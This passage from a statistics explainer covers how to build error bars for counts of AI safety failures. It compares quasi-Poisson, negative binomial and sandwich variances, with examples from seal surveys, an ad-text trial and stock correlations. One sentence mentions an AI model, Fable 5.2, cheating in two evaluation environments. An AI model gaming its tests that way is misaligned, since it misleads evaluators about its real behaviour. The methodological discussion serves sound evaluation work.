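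Statisticians use "robust" both for estimates that remain valid when the variance function is wrong and for methods that resist outliers. Quasi-likelihood is not robust in the second sense, and Firth notes that it is as sensitive to outliers as least squares. If a logging fault had turned A's count of 8 into 80 in the imaginary evaluation, A's estimated mean would have risen from 2 to 14 failures per scenario. The estimate of φ would also have risen, which would have widened the error bar without correcting the mean.

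### Linear and quadratic variance

The main alternative to the quasi-Poisson is the *negative binomial* distribution, for which

Var(y) = μ + λμ².

The negative binomial variance is 1 + λμ times the mean, so the ratio of variance to mean grows with the mean, while in the quasi-Poisson it is a constant φ. The two variances can be equal at any single mean, when φ = 1 + λμ, so they differ only when expected counts vary between observations.

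Different causes of overdispersion lead to different variance rules. If failures come in bursts, and a longer exposure brings more bursts of the same typical size, the variance is proportional to the mean. For example, bursts of exactly three failures, occurring at random, give φ = 3 at any exposure. If scenarios differ persistently in difficulty, and so in failure rate, more exposure widens the differences between their counts, and the variance is quadratic in the mean. The design effect 1 + (m − 1)ρ follows the same pattern, since it grows with the number of runs. Firth notes that analysts often consider the quadratic rule more realistic.

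The choice affects the estimates as well as the error bars, because V determines the weights. Ver Hoef and Boveng (2007), in *Quasi-Poisson vs. negative binomial regression*, give an example from aerial surveys of harbour seals at 423 sites in Alaska over ten days in August 1998. The number of seals on shore depends on the date, the time of day and the tide, so Ver Hoef and Boveng used regression to adjust the counts to the best conditions for seeing seals. They estimated φ = 25.91 for the quasi-Poisson and λ = 0.7717 for the negative binomial.

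These regressions weight a site's relative deviation from its expected count μ by μ/φ under the quasi-Poisson and by μ/(1 + λμ) under the negative binomial. The estimated parameters give the following weights.

| Expected seals at the site | Quasi-Poisson weight | Negative binomial weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| 32 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.86 | 1.28 |

The two rules give the same variance at about 32 expected seals. Under the quasi-Poisson, a site with 100 expected seals has ten times the weight of a site with 10. Under the negative binomial it has only 12% more, so the many small sites have much more influence on the estimated effect of the date. The adjusted total for 18 August was 38,884 seals with the quasi-Poisson and 80,609 with the negative binomial.

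Ver Hoef and Boveng then fitted the negative binomial to large and small sites separately. The date effect for the large sites closely matched the quasi-Poisson result. For the small sites, the adjusted total fell from 84,343 on 18 August to 5,091 on 21 August, which does not fit what they know about how seals move. They preferred the quasi-Poisson for these data, partly because they wanted to estimate the total and most seals live at large sites. They also plotted average squared residuals against fitted means, a useful check for any count data. The quadratic rule fitted slightly better at small means, and the linear rule fitted much better at large ones. They stress that neither method is better in general, and that the two gave similar results for most of their other surveys.

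This problem often doesn't arise in AI evaluations. If every scenario has the same exposure and the only explanatory variable is the AI model, all of a model's scenarios have the same expected count and so the same weight. Both methods then estimate each model's failure rate as its total failures divided by its total exposure. In data from deployed systems, exposure can vary. Suppose an agent fails 3 times in one hour at one company and 100 times in 100 hours at another. The quasi-Poisson estimate is 103/101, or 1.0 failures per hour. The negative binomial estimate with λ = 1 is 1.8, because the single hour counts for almost as much as the hundred. The quasi-Poisson estimate describes an average hour of use, while the negative binomial estimate is closer to the rate at an average company.

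When expected counts are small, the data may not show which of the two rules fits better. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) analysed monthly counts of AI incidents with a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75. A linear rule with φ = 1.2 gives a variance of 0.74, and the best-fitting negative binomial, with λ = 0.5, gives 0.81. The negative binomial fitted only slightly better than the Poisson.

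### How robust negative binomial regression is

The negative binomial has the clear advantage of providing a full distribution. topmodels' *Basics*, a tutorial for an R package, compares the methods on visits to the doctor by 4,406 older Americans, of whom 683 made no visits. The Poisson distribution predicts 46 people with no visits, and the negative binomial predicts 618. The quasi-Poisson, with φ̂ = 6.98, makes no prediction because it does not specify the probability of zero. An evaluator who needs the probability that an AI model completes a month without a failure must therefore assume a distribution.

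Lawless (1987), in *Negative binomial and mixed Poisson regression*, studied what happens when the counts don't follow a negative binomial distribution. As with quasi-likelihood, the estimated coefficients remain consistent if the formula for the mean is correct, but their standard errors are generally wrong. Lawless calculated the error for counts from a distribution with a longer tail than the negative binomial but a variance of the same quadratic form. The estimated variances were between 83% and 100% of the correct ones, so the standard errors were at most 9% too small. Lawless warns that the standard errors can be "substantially off" if the variance depends on the mean in a quite different way.

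Even the method of estimating λ can affect the standard errors. Lawless reanalysed damage incidents for 35 ships, with months in service as the exposure. Maximum likelihood gave an estimate of 0 for λ, which reduces the negative binomial to the Poisson. A moment estimate, which chooses λ so that the Pearson statistic equals n − p, gave 0.149. The estimated effect of operating in the later of two periods was nearly the same under both methods, but its standard error differed.

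| Method | Log rate ratio, later against earlier period | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial, λ = 0 (maximum likelihood) | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Quasi-Poisson, φ = 1.69 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Negative binomial, λ = 0.149 (moments) | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The effect is more than three standard errors from zero in the first row and only 1.4 in the last. The dataset has 26 residual degrees of freedom, too few to estimate the dispersion precisely.

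Some analysts fix λ instead of estimating it. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) audited how many brands AI models name when they answer the same question repeatedly, and compared groups of answers using a negative binomial regression with λ fixed at 1. That is the default in the Python library statsmodels, which treats λ as a known constant. One set of Gemini answers had a mean of 11.76 brands and a variance of 11.94, almost equal, as they would be under a Poisson distribution. With λ = 1, the assumed variance is 11.76 + 11.76², or about 150, more than twelve times the observed variance.

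In this case the error did little harm. Żatuchin found that Gemini named 11.3 brands per answer for male gift recipients and 12.9 for female ones, with 20 answers in each group. The published 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.75 to 1.02, which implies a standard error of about 0.08 on the log scale. A model-based standard error with λ = 1 would have been about 0.33, giving an interval of 0.46 to 1.68. The published interval is narrower because, for this kind of regression, the software by default computes standard errors from the residuals, not the assumed variance. An analyst who switched to model-based standard errors would have needed to estimate λ first.

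### One φ for two AI models that differ

Quasi-likelihood usually applies a single φ to all the data. That is a strong assumption when comparing AI models, because they can differ in how consistently they fail as well as in how often.

Suppose AI models A and B have equal exposure and equal numbers of scenarios, and that A has 20 failures and B has 200. The true φ is 1.2 for A, whose failures are scattered almost at random, and 8 for B, whose failures are heavily clustered. Each scenario contributes equally to the Pearson estimate, so with many scenarios the pooled φ is close to (1.2 + 8)/2 = 4.6. The standard error of the log rate ratio is then

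√[4.6 × (1/20 + 1/200)] = 0.50.

The correct calculation uses each AI model's own φ:

√(1.2/20 + 8/200) = 0.32.

The pooled error bar is much too wide, so a real difference between the two AI models could go unnoticed. If the two φ values are swapped, so that A has the clustered failures, the pooled φ is still 4.6 and the pooled standard error is still 0.50, but the correct standard error is now √(8/20 + 1.2/200) = 0.64.

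| True φ of A (20 failures) | True φ of B (200 failures) | Standard error, pooled φ | Correct standard error | Coverage of nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.32 | above 99% |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | about 88% |

The smaller count dominates the uncertainty in a rate ratio, because 1/20 is ten times 1/200. Its φ therefore matters most, but pooling gives both φ values equal weight. The pooled variance minus the correct variance is

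½ × (φ_B − φ_A) × (1/Y_A − 1/Y_B).

When A has fewer failures, the second bracket is positive, so the sign of the difference depends only on which φ is larger. The error bar is too narrow when failures are more clustered in the AI model that has fewer of them. If the two failure counts are equal, the difference is zero and pooling does no harm. In the cockpit benchmark, qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash are close to this case, with almost identical success rates but different correlations between runs.

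The dangerous combination is quite plausible in safety testing. A developer might remove most of an AI model's failures but miss a few situations in which it still fails consistently. Fable 5.2's cheating, which was concentrated in two environments, followed this pattern. If the other model fails more often but less predictably, a pooled φ makes the evidence for the safer model look stronger than it is. In the swapped example, the estimated rate ratio is 10. The pooled interval, from 3.7 to 27, appears to support a claim that A is at least three times as safe as B, but the correct interval, from 2.9 to 35, does not quite support it.

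With equal numbers of scenarios, the pooled variance is never less than half the correct one, so coverage cannot fall below about 83%. Unequal numbers remove this limit, because the pooled φ is weighted towards the AI model with more scenarios. If B had nine times as many scenarios as A in the swapped example, with the same failure counts, the pooled φ would be 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.9. The standard error would be 0.32, half the correct value, and coverage would be about 68%.

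A negative binomial with one λ for both AI models does better in the example with equal numbers of scenarios. With the moment estimate of λ, the standard errors are about 0.33 and 0.60, where the correct values are 0.32 and 0.64. But this accuracy also depends on the equal numbers, and the data may contradict the assumption of a shared λ.

The direct solution is to give each AI model its own dispersion parameter. *Sample size for comparing negative binomial rates in noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2017) does this for medical trials by fitting a separate regression to each treatment group. In the imaginary evaluation with 12 and 36 failures, the separate estimates of φ are 5.0 for A and 1.5 for B, and the standard error of the log rate ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.68. However, the standard error depends most on the φ of the AI model with fewer failures, which also has the least data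 for estimating φ. Separate values of φ also leave the variance function unchanged, so an analyst who doubts that function needs a standard error based on the residuals.

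## The sandwich variance: standard errors that do not rely on the variance rule

A quasi-likelihood standard error can be wrong if the variance function has the wrong shape, because φ only rescales that function. The sandwich variance instead uses the squared residuals in place of an assumed variance. The estimated failure rates and rate ratios stay the same, so an analyst can fit a quasi-Poisson regression as usual and change only how the standard errors are computed.

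### Deriving the estimator

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate β, the log failure rate of one AI model. Let uᵢ(β) be scenario i's term in the estimating equation. For the quasi-Poisson model with one unit of exposure per scenario, this term is the residual, uᵢ(β) = yᵢ − exp(β). The estimate β̂ is the value of β at which the terms sum to zero.

The outer layers of the sandwich come from the sensitivity of this equation, which is how fast the sum falls as β rises:

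S = −(d/dβ) Σᵢ uᵢ(β).

Because the counts are random, the sum is usually not exactly zero at the true β. If it equals 5 there and S is 50, β must rise by about 5/50 = 0.1 to bring the sum down to zero, so β̂ is about 0.1 too high. In general,

β̂ − β ≈ Σᵢ uᵢ(β) / S.

In a large sample S is nearly constant, so the variance of β̂ is the variance of the sum divided by S².

The middle layer estimates the variance of the sum. If the scenarios are independent, this is the total of the variances of the terms. Quasi-likelihood takes each variance from the rule φV(μ). The sandwich uses the observed squares instead:

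M = Σᵢ uᵢ(β̂)².

Each term has mean zero at the true β, so its expected square equals its variance. A single square is a very poor estimate of one scenario's variance, since it comes from one observation. But the analyst needs only the sum of the variances, and over many scenarios the errors in the individual squares largely cancel.

Putting the layers together gives

Var(β̂) ≈ S⁻¹ × M × S⁻¹,

which for a single parameter is M/S². In a regression with several parameters, each uᵢ is a column of numbers, M is the sum of the matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ, and S is a matrix of derivatives. The formula keeps the same form, and Geyer (2013), in *5601 Notes*, compares the middle matrix to a piece of ham between two pieces of bread.

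The dispersion parameter φ does not affect the result, because multiplying every term by a constant c multiplies S by c and M by c², and the two changes cancel. If the quasi-Poisson variance rule is right, M is close to φS in a large sample, so the sandwich gives φ/S, the same as the model-based variance. If the rule is wrong, M still estimates the true variance of the sum. In the earlier example, the quasi-Poisson variance of the total failure count was 412 and the true variance was 615. The squared residuals around the true means have an expected sum of 615.

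*Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Brown and colleagues, 2019) traces this kind of inference to Eicker (1963) and Huber (1967), among others. Halbert White developed it systematically in articles from 1980 onwards, and showed that the squared residuals add up to a valid estimate even though each is a poor estimate on its own. Liang and Zeger (1986) built it into a method for clustered data, such as repeated measurements of the same patient, which adds up the terms within each cluster before squaring. The resulting standard errors have several names, including "robust", "Huber–White" and "cluster-robust". They are very common in some fields. *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix* (King and Roberts, 2015) found them in 66% of the regression articles that the *American Political Science Review* published between 2009 and 2012.

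### Failure rates for one and two AI models

For one AI model with equal exposure in every scenario, the sensitivity S is n exp(β̂). This equals nȳ, the total failure count. The middle layer is the sum of squared deviations from the mean count, so

Var(log failure rate) ≈ Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / (Σyᵢ)².

If exposure varies, the fitted count for each scenario takes the place of ȳ.

Claude Opus 4.8 had 589 compromised runs on V³AST-Bench across 769 combinations of a task and a harness, and the squared deviations add up to 1,604. The log failure rate therefore has a variance of 1,604/589² = 0.0046 and a standard error of 0.068. The failure rate itself is 19.1%, so its standard error is 6.8% of that, or 1.30 percentage points. The calculation based on the intracluster correlation gave the same figure, but the sandwich formula doesn't require ρ or the binomial variance.

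In this simple case, the quasi-Poisson variance, φ̂/Σyᵢ, is n/(n − 1) times the sandwich variance, so the two are nearly equal unless there are few scenarios. The two methods can differ substantially when expected counts vary between scenarios or when one φ covers several AI models.

With two AI models, each failure rate depends only on that AI model's own scenarios, and the sandwich variances add:

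Var(log rate ratio) ≈ Σ_A(yᵢ − ȳ_A)² / Y_A² + Σ_B(yᵢ − ȳ_B)² / Y_B².

The first sum runs over A's scenarios and the second over B's. In a large sample, the first sum is close to φ_A × Y_A and the second to φ_B × Y_B. The formula therefore becomes φ_A/Y_A + φ_B/Y_B, which is the correct variance when each AI model has its own dispersion. It corrects the error from a shared φ, including in the dangerous case where the AI model with fewer failures has more clustered failures. It also works when the two AI models have different numbers of scenarios.

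In the imaginary evaluation with 12 failures for A and 36 for B, the squared deviations add up to 50 and 46. The sandwich variance is 50/12² + 46/36² = 0.38, and the standard error is 0.62. Separate values of φ gave 0.68. The sandwich standard error is smaller only because its variance omits the factor n/(n − 1), which is 6/5 here, so it is reliable only in large samples.

### What the sandwich still needs

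The sandwich still depends on the formula for the mean. If that formula is wrong, there is no true parameter value for β̂ to approach. Geyer shows that a maximum likelihood estimate then approaches the best approximation to the truth that the model allows. The sandwich gives a valid standard error for the estimate of this value, but the analyst has to decide whether the value is worth knowing.

The sandwich also requires independent units. Its middle layer adds up the squared terms but omits the products of terms from different units, so it does not account for correlation between units. If an analyst entered the 3,076 runs of Opus 4.8 one by one, instead of as 769 totals, the squared residuals would add up to exactly np(1 − p), giving the binomial standard error of 0.71 points instead of 1.30. The "robust" option in a statistics package therefore does not correct for clustering unless the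 analyst specifies the clusters.

Finally, the sandwich variance requires many units, with no small group of them dominating the total. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) examined 21 articles in the *American Economic Review* that used cluster-robust standard errors and found that the results might be misleading in 16 of them. Even with many units, the sandwich has drawbacks. Buja and colleagues note that it can be less efficient than the usual standard error when the statistical model is correct, and that it is very sensitive to heavy-tailed data.

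Sandwich standard errors can be larger or smaller than model-based ones. Buja and colleagues compared the two in a linear regression of the number of homeless people in 505 areas of Los Angeles. For the six explanatory variables, the sandwich standard error was between 0.58 and 1.84 times the model-based one. The estimated effect of industrial buildings was 2.8 model-based standard errors from zero, but only 1.5 sandwich standard errors. The model-based standard error is too small when the residuals are largest at extreme values of an explanatory variable, because those observations have the most influence on the slope. With failure counts, it is similarly too small if the scenarios with the most exposure also have the most excess variance.

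### Freedman's objection

The statistician David Freedman doubted that the method was of much use. Freedman (2006), in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"*, argued from two premises:

- If the statistical model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are nearly correct too, so the sandwich is unlikely to help much.
- If the statistical model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may help with the variance, but the parameters are probably meaningless, except perhaps as descriptive statistics.

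In the first case the sandwich is unnecessary, and in the second it gives a standard error for an estimate that is not useful. Freedman also stressed that the method does not account for bias. A large sample makes a biased estimate look more certain without removing the bias.

King and Roberts instead see a gap between the usual and the robust standard errors as a warning that the statistical model is wrong somewhere. They ask why readers should trust the unchecked parts of a model when one part has failed. They recommend that analysts find the cause and revise the model until the two standard errors roughly agree.

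One of their examples is Büthe and Milner's study of whether trade agreements increase foreign investment. The coefficient for membership of the world trade system was 1.08, with a usual standard error of 0.21 and a cluster-robust one of 0.41. King and Roberts traced the gap to trends over time. The study had removed the same straight-line trend from every country, although the trends differed between countries and many were curved. When King and Roberts allowed each country its own curved trend, the two standard errors moved much closer together and the effect of membership was no longer significant.

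In another example, Dreher and Jensen used a Poisson regression to study how many conditions the International Monetary Fund attaches to its loans. The usual standard error for the main coefficient was 3.73 and the robust one was 6.28. The counts were overdispersed, and none was below five. King and Roberts replaced the Poisson with a negative binomial distribution that excludes counts from zero to four, and the usual standard error became 6.06 and the robust one 6.76.

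But a gap does not show which part of the statistical model is wrong. King and Roberts also simulated negative binomial counts and fitted a Poisson regression with the correct formula for the mean. The gap grew with the overdispersion. In that situation the sandwich works as intended, because it corrects the standard errors for the wrong variance rule.

### Replies from Buja and Aronow

Freedman asked why anyone should care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter". Buja and colleagues reply that flawed statistical models are unavoidable, and that a parameter defined as a best approximation can still have a useful meaning. In a linear regression with one explanatory variable, for example, the slope is a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of observations, so it describes the overall direction of a relationship even if the relationship is curved.

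They also see a problem with the repeated revision that King and Roberts recommend. An analyst who keeps changing the model until the residuals look right has used the data to choose it, which can invalidate the resulting standard errors. They still think every regression should include diagnostic checks.

Their defence needs an important qualification because, if the true relationship is curved, the best straight line depends on where the observations lie. Two studies of the same relationship can then estimate different slopes only because they sampled different ranges. A sandwich standard error is valid for each slope but does not make the slopes comparable.

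Peter Aronow's *A Note on "How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems"* (2016) replies to King and Roberts. The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes its central argument in a blog post, *A debate about robust standard errors*. Aronow starts from the economist Charles Manski's principle that inference becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger. A model that leaves the distribution open assumes less than one that specifies it fully, so Aronow thinks research would lose credibility if analysts had to adopt a full distribution without a strong theoretical reason. Aronow makes an exception for small samples, where extra assumptions can improve precision and the usual standard errors may be preferable.

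Gelman is not persuaded that fewer assumptions always make inference more credible, because the result also depends on how the analyst fits the statistical model. He prefers to model clustering and unequal variances directly. In the comments, he adds that a method that corrects only the standard errors is "leaving information on the table", because a better description of the variation could also improve the estimates.

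Aronow's argument is a good reason not to require a negative binomial or beta-binomial distribution when the analyst only wants an average rate. It helps less against Freedman's second premise, because leaving the distribution unspecified does not correct a wrong formula for the mean.

### The objection applied to failure counts

Freedman's first premise treats the statistical model as right or wrong as a whole. That is reasonable for independent yes/no outcomes, which were Freedman's main concern, because the probability of a yes/no outcome determines its variance. For failure counts, however, the mean and the variance are separate assumptions. For Opus 4.8 on V³AST-Bench, the average failure rate is a good estimate, but the binomial standard error for new tasks is too small by a factor of 1.8.

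The second premise does not apply to a simple comparison of two average failure rates on a fixed mix of scenarios. The statistical model has one parameter for each AI model, the log of its average failure rate, so it has no curve or adjustment that could be wrong. King and Roberts exempt this case from their warning. They point out that a sample mean is an unbiased estimate of the population mean without any assumption about the distribution, and that its correct variance equals the robust one.

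The averages depend on the mix of scenarios. Suppose AI model A averages one failure per scenario everywhere, while B averages one in routine scenarios and five in hard ones. The rate ratio of B to A is then 3 if half the scenarios are hard, but 1.4 if one in ten is. The sandwich gives a valid standard error for either ratio, but neither ratio applies to a deployment with a different share of hard tasks.

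Freedman's objection applies more strongly to regressions with covariates. For example, a regression that adjusts for the harness usually assumes that the rate ratio between two AI models is the same in every harness. If it isn't, the coefficient combines the different ratios in a way that depends on how many runs each harness contributed.

Time trends can cause worse errors. Suppose the average number of failures per deployment in six successive months is 1, 2, 4, 8, 8 and 8, because users give agents harder work each month until the fourth and then keep the difficulty constant. A is in service for the first three months and B for the last three, with equal numbers of deployments each month. The two AI models would fail equally often on any given date, so the true rate ratio is 1. An analyst fits a Poisson regression with a term for the AI model and a constant monthly growth rate. The estimated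 growth is about 16% a month, which is too slow for the early months and too fast for the later ones. The regression attributes the rest of the increase to the switch from A to B, so B appears to fail 2.2 times as often as A.

Collecting more data would only narrow the interval around 2.2. Comparing the standard errors would also do little to reveal the problem. If the counts in each month have a Poisson distribution, the sandwich standard error is only about 24% larger than the usual one, and an analyst who expected some overdispersion would probably not investigate further. A plot of the monthly rates would show the problem much more clearly.

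### A trial of AI-written advertisements

A large experiment at Meta shows how much quasi-likelihood and sandwich standard errors can differ on the same data. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) tested AdLlama, a language model that suggests alternative wordings for advertisements and that they had trained to attract clicks. In the experiment, 34,849 advertisers received suggestions for ten weeks in 2024 from either AdLlama or an older AI model that imitated a set of chosen advertisements, with the model assigned at random. The outcome was each advertiser's clicks as a share of *impressions*, the number of times users saw its advertisements. Like safety failures, clicks are counts with a known exposure.

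A regression adjusted for advertisers' earlier performance gave a log rate ratio of 0.0651, or 6.7% more clicks per impression with AdLlama. The quasi-binomial regression gave the same coefficient but a very different standard error.

| Method | Log rate ratio | Standard error | 95% interval for the increase in click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-binomial, φ = 8.4 | 0.0651 | 0.0073 | 5.2% to 8.3% |
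| Sandwich | 0.0651 | 0.0299 | 0.7% to 13.2% |

Jiang and colleagues used the sandwich for their main result and reported the quasi-binomial as an alternative. They note that the quasi-binomial standard errors are "significantly less conservative" but call the overall results qualitatively similar. Both methods favour AdLlama, but the evidence appears much stronger with the quasi-binomial, which puts the estimate 8.9 standard errors from zero, compared with 2.2 for the sandwich.

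The most likely reason is that advertisers differ widely in size. Before the trial, they averaged about 16 million impressions each, with a standard deviation of about 144 million, so a few advertisers must have had far more than the rest. If click rates differ persistently between advertisers, the dispersion grows with the number of impressions, as in the design effect 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With a correlation ρ of 0.001, φ is about 2 for an advertiser with a thousand impressions and about 1,000 for one with a million.

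The Pearson estimate of φ gives each advertiser equal weight, but the largest advertisers contribute most of the clicks and most of the uncertainty. Suppose 99 advertisers have a thousand impressions each and one has a million. The average φ is about 12, but the uncertainty in the overall click rate depends on the average weighted by impressions, which is about 911. The quasi-binomial standard error would therefore be too small by a factor of nearly nine. In the actual trial, φ would have had to be about 140 instead of 8.4 for the quasi-binomial standard error to match the sandwich standard error. An evaluator who pools failure counts from a few heavily used deployments and many small ones could underestimate the standard error for the same reason.

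An analyst who uses the sandwich must still choose which mean to estimate. Jiang and colleagues also compared the overall click rates without adjustment, using a standard error equivalent to the two-group sandwich formula. The rates were 3.04% with the older AI model and 3.44% with AdLlama, an increase of 13%, which is about twice the adjusted estimate and far outside the quasi-binomial interval. Random assignment prevents systematic differences between the groups in both comparisons, but a few very large advertisers can still cause substantial chance differences.

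### Standard errors a hundred times too small

An even larger gap appears in *Systemic Correlation by Simple Counting* (Hansen and Zheng, November 2026), which measures how closely American stocks move together. For each of 9,067 trading days, Hansen and Zheng counted how many of the roughly 120,000 pairs of companies in the S&P 500 had stocks that moved in the same direction. They then used the binomial distribution as a quasi-likelihood to estimate how the expected proportion of matching pairs changes from one day to the next. The robust standard errors were 92 to 120 times the conventional ones, which treat the pairs as independent and do not correct for overdispersion.

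The pairs are far from independent. Each company belongs to about 500 of them, and all companies react to the same news. The numbers of rising and falling shares determine the number of matching pairs. If 250 of 500 shares rise and the rest fall, 50% of the pairs match; if 400 rise, 68% match. One piece of news can therefore change the outcome of tens of thousands of pairs. The variance of the daily proportion of matching pairs was about 6,600 times the binomial variance, so a day's 120,000 pairs carried as much information as about 18 independent ones.

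King and Roberts would regard such a gap as strong evidence of a faulty statistical model, and the binomial variance was indeed badly wrong. But the formula for the mean held up well. Hansen and Zheng refitted it with two distributions that allow for a common influence on all shares, one of them a beta-binomial. The robust standard errors were then only 20% to 30% larger than the conventional ones, and the estimated daily correlations barely changed (the old and new series had a correlation of 0.997). Hansen and Zheng conclude that the huge overdispersion is not evidence against their formula for the mean, because both new distributions imply overdispersion of about this size. The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to how wrong the estimates are. In the invented six-month example, a gap of 24% accompanied a rate ratio that was wrong by a factor of 2.2.

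A single dispersion parameter would have removed most of the gap in the stock market study. The square root of 6,600 is 81, so a quasi-binomial correction would have left the robust standard errors only about 1.1 to 1.5 times as large as the corrected ones. The number of pairs changes little from day to day, so one φ suits nearly every day. But the advertisers' impressions varied so much that no single φ could describe both small and large advertisers.

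## Which observations are independent: runs, scenarios or groups of scenarios

The sandwich variance adds up squared residuals from independent units, so an analyst has to decide what counts as a unit. In a safety evaluation, the unit could be a run, a scenario or a group of scenarios that share something, such as a template. The choice does not change the estimated failure rate, but it can make the standard error several times larger or smaller.

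### Adding residuals within clusters

As the runs of Claude Opus 4.8 showed, a sandwich computed on individual yes/no runs only reproduces the binomial standard error. With n runs and an estimated failure rate of p̂, the np̂ failed runs each have a residual of 1 − p̂, and the n(1 − p̂) other runs each have a residual of −p̂. The squared residuals add up to

np̂(1 − p̂)² + n(1 − p̂)p̂² = np̂(1 − p̂),

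which is the binomial variance. The result is the same whether the failures are scattered over a hundred scenarios or all come from one.

The clustered sandwich adds the residuals within each cluster before squaring them:

Var(p̂) ≈ (1/n²) × Σ_c [Σ_(i in c) (yᵢ − p̂)]²,

where c runs over the clusters. Squaring a sum also produces the products of different residuals from the same cluster. If runs in a cluster tend to fail together, these products are mostly positive and the variance rises. If the runs are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the binomial variance remains.

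Opus 4.8 failed in 19.1% of its runs on V³AST-Bench, so each compromised run has a residual of 0.81. When all four runs of a task and harness combination were compromised, their residuals contribute 2.6 to the total if squared separately and 10.5 if added before squaring. A combination with two compromised runs contributes about the same either way (1.4 and 1.5). Over all 769 combinations, adding before squaring raises the total from 476 to 1,604, which raises the standard error from 0.71 to 1.30 percentage points.

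Miller (2024) applied this formula to results from Anthropic's models on three capability benchmarks in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper behind Anthropic's advice on error bars. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has the same mathematics problem in several languages.

| Benchmark | Naive standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
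|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The clusters contain about 16 questions on average in DROP, 10 in MGSM and 3 in RACE-H. If all the clusters in a benchmark were the same size, the design effect would imply ρ values of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. DROP has the largest ratio because it has the largest clusters and the strongest correlation.

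Miller also warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question as if they were independent, which an analyst does by entering each run as a separate observation.

### Three standard errors from the same data

Grouping the data is not always safer. *Sandwiches and aggregation*, a blog post by the statistician Thomas Lumley, works through an example in which a Poisson regression compares two treatments using 130,662 yes/no outcomes from four subgroups. An analyst can enter the outcomes one by one or as eight totals, one for each treatment in each subgroup, with the number of observations as the exposure. Both versions give the same log rate ratio, about 0.02, but the standard errors differ.

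| Units treated as independent | Small-sample correction | Standard error of the log rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Individual outcomes | Makes almost no difference | 0.021 |
| Eight totals | Enlarges the residuals of influential totals | 0.056 |
| Eight totals | Multiplies the variance by 8/7 | 0.014 |

The last two rows differ only in the correction. With eight totals and five fitted parameters, the fitted counts follow the observed ones closely, so the residuals are too small. The correction in the second row enlarges each residual, and does so more when the total has more influence on its own fitted value. It multiplies the residuals of the two largest totals by about five. The correction in the last row barely changes the result, which would be 0.013 with no correction. When the choice of correction matters this much, there are too few units for either figure to be reliable.

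Lumley concludes that 0.021 is right, because the individual observations were the independent units when the data were collected. Treating the totals as independent assumes that repeating the study would redraw whole subgroups, which Lumley thinks is not the relevant kind of repetition. If the formula for the mean is correct, both approaches estimate the same variance in large samples. If the treatment works better in some subgroups than in others, only the totals approach counts that difference as noise. Lumley also computed the middle of the sandwich from the binomial variance instead of the residuals, and got 0.021 from both the individual observations and the totals.

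The same reasoning favours using totals for Opus 4.8. Feng and colleagues wrote the tasks and then ran each one four times in every harness, so repeating the study with new tasks would replace four runs at once. The model's 3,076 runs are therefore not independent draws from a large pool of possible runs.

### Rerunning a benchmark or drawing new scenarios

Which unit to use therefore depends on whether the error bar should reflect rerunning the same scenarios or drawing new ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation between an AI model's answers to the same question *prediction variance*, and the variation in expected score between questions *data variance*. If each combination of task and harness counts as a question, data variance is 79% of the total variance for Opus 4.8, and ρ measures this share.

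Feng and colleagues ran the full benchmark four times and scheduled the first pass over all combinations before the second began. The failure rate of Opus 4.8 had a standard deviation of 0.64 points across the four passes, whereas 769 independent runs that all had the same failure probability would give 1.42 points. For all 11 AI models in the study, the spread was smaller than independent runs would produce.

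The spread is small because each pass reuses the same tasks. A task that Opus 4.8 fails every time adds one failure to every pass, and a task that it never fails adds none, so neither contributes any variation. If combination j has failure probability pⱼ, the variance of one pass's failure count is

Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) = N p(1 − p) × (1 − ρ),

where N is the number of combinations and p is the average of the pⱼ. With ρ = 0.79, the expected standard deviation is 1.42 × √0.21 = 0.65 points, almost exactly what Feng and colleagues observed.

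An analyst who had only the four totals might fit a quasi-Poisson model to them. The totals average 147 failures and have a variance of about 24, so φ̂ is about 0.16. Multiplying by √φ̂ shrinks the standard error of the overall failure rate from 0.79 percentage points to 0.32. Grouping the same runs by task and harness gives φ ≈ 3.4. The two results are consistent because a high ρ lowers the dispersion between passes by the factor 1 − ρ and raises the dispersion between tasks by the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

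| Repetition that the error bar describes | Standard error for Opus 4.8 (points) |
|---|---|
| Running the same tasks again | 0.32 |
| Binomial formula, 3,076 independent runs | 0.71 |
| Drawing new combinations of task and harness | 1.30 |

Even for reruns of the same tasks, a few totals are a poor basis for an error bar. Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions and estimated the rerun variance both from the five total scores and from the spread of answers within each question. The variance of the first estimate was about 500 times that of the second. For Opus 4.8, the four totals alone are compatible with a standard deviation from about 0.4 to 2.4 points, a range that includes the 1.42 points for independent runs. The counts for each combination show that the true value is close to 0.65.

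Wang thinks that rerun noise is enough only when the specific questions are what matters, as in a driving test with published questions or an attempt on famous open problems. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for using only rerun noise. Wang gives the example of a test with 100 true-or-false questions on which one AI model gets 50 right, another gets 52 right, and both always give the same answers. The rerun noise is zero, so the second model appears certain to be better. But across new sets of 100 questions, each score would vary with a standard deviation of 5.

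The rerun standard error is right for a developer who wants to know whether an update raised the failure rate on an unchanged test suite, but not for a regulator who uses the suite to judge how an AI model will behave in situations outside it.

### When to cluster

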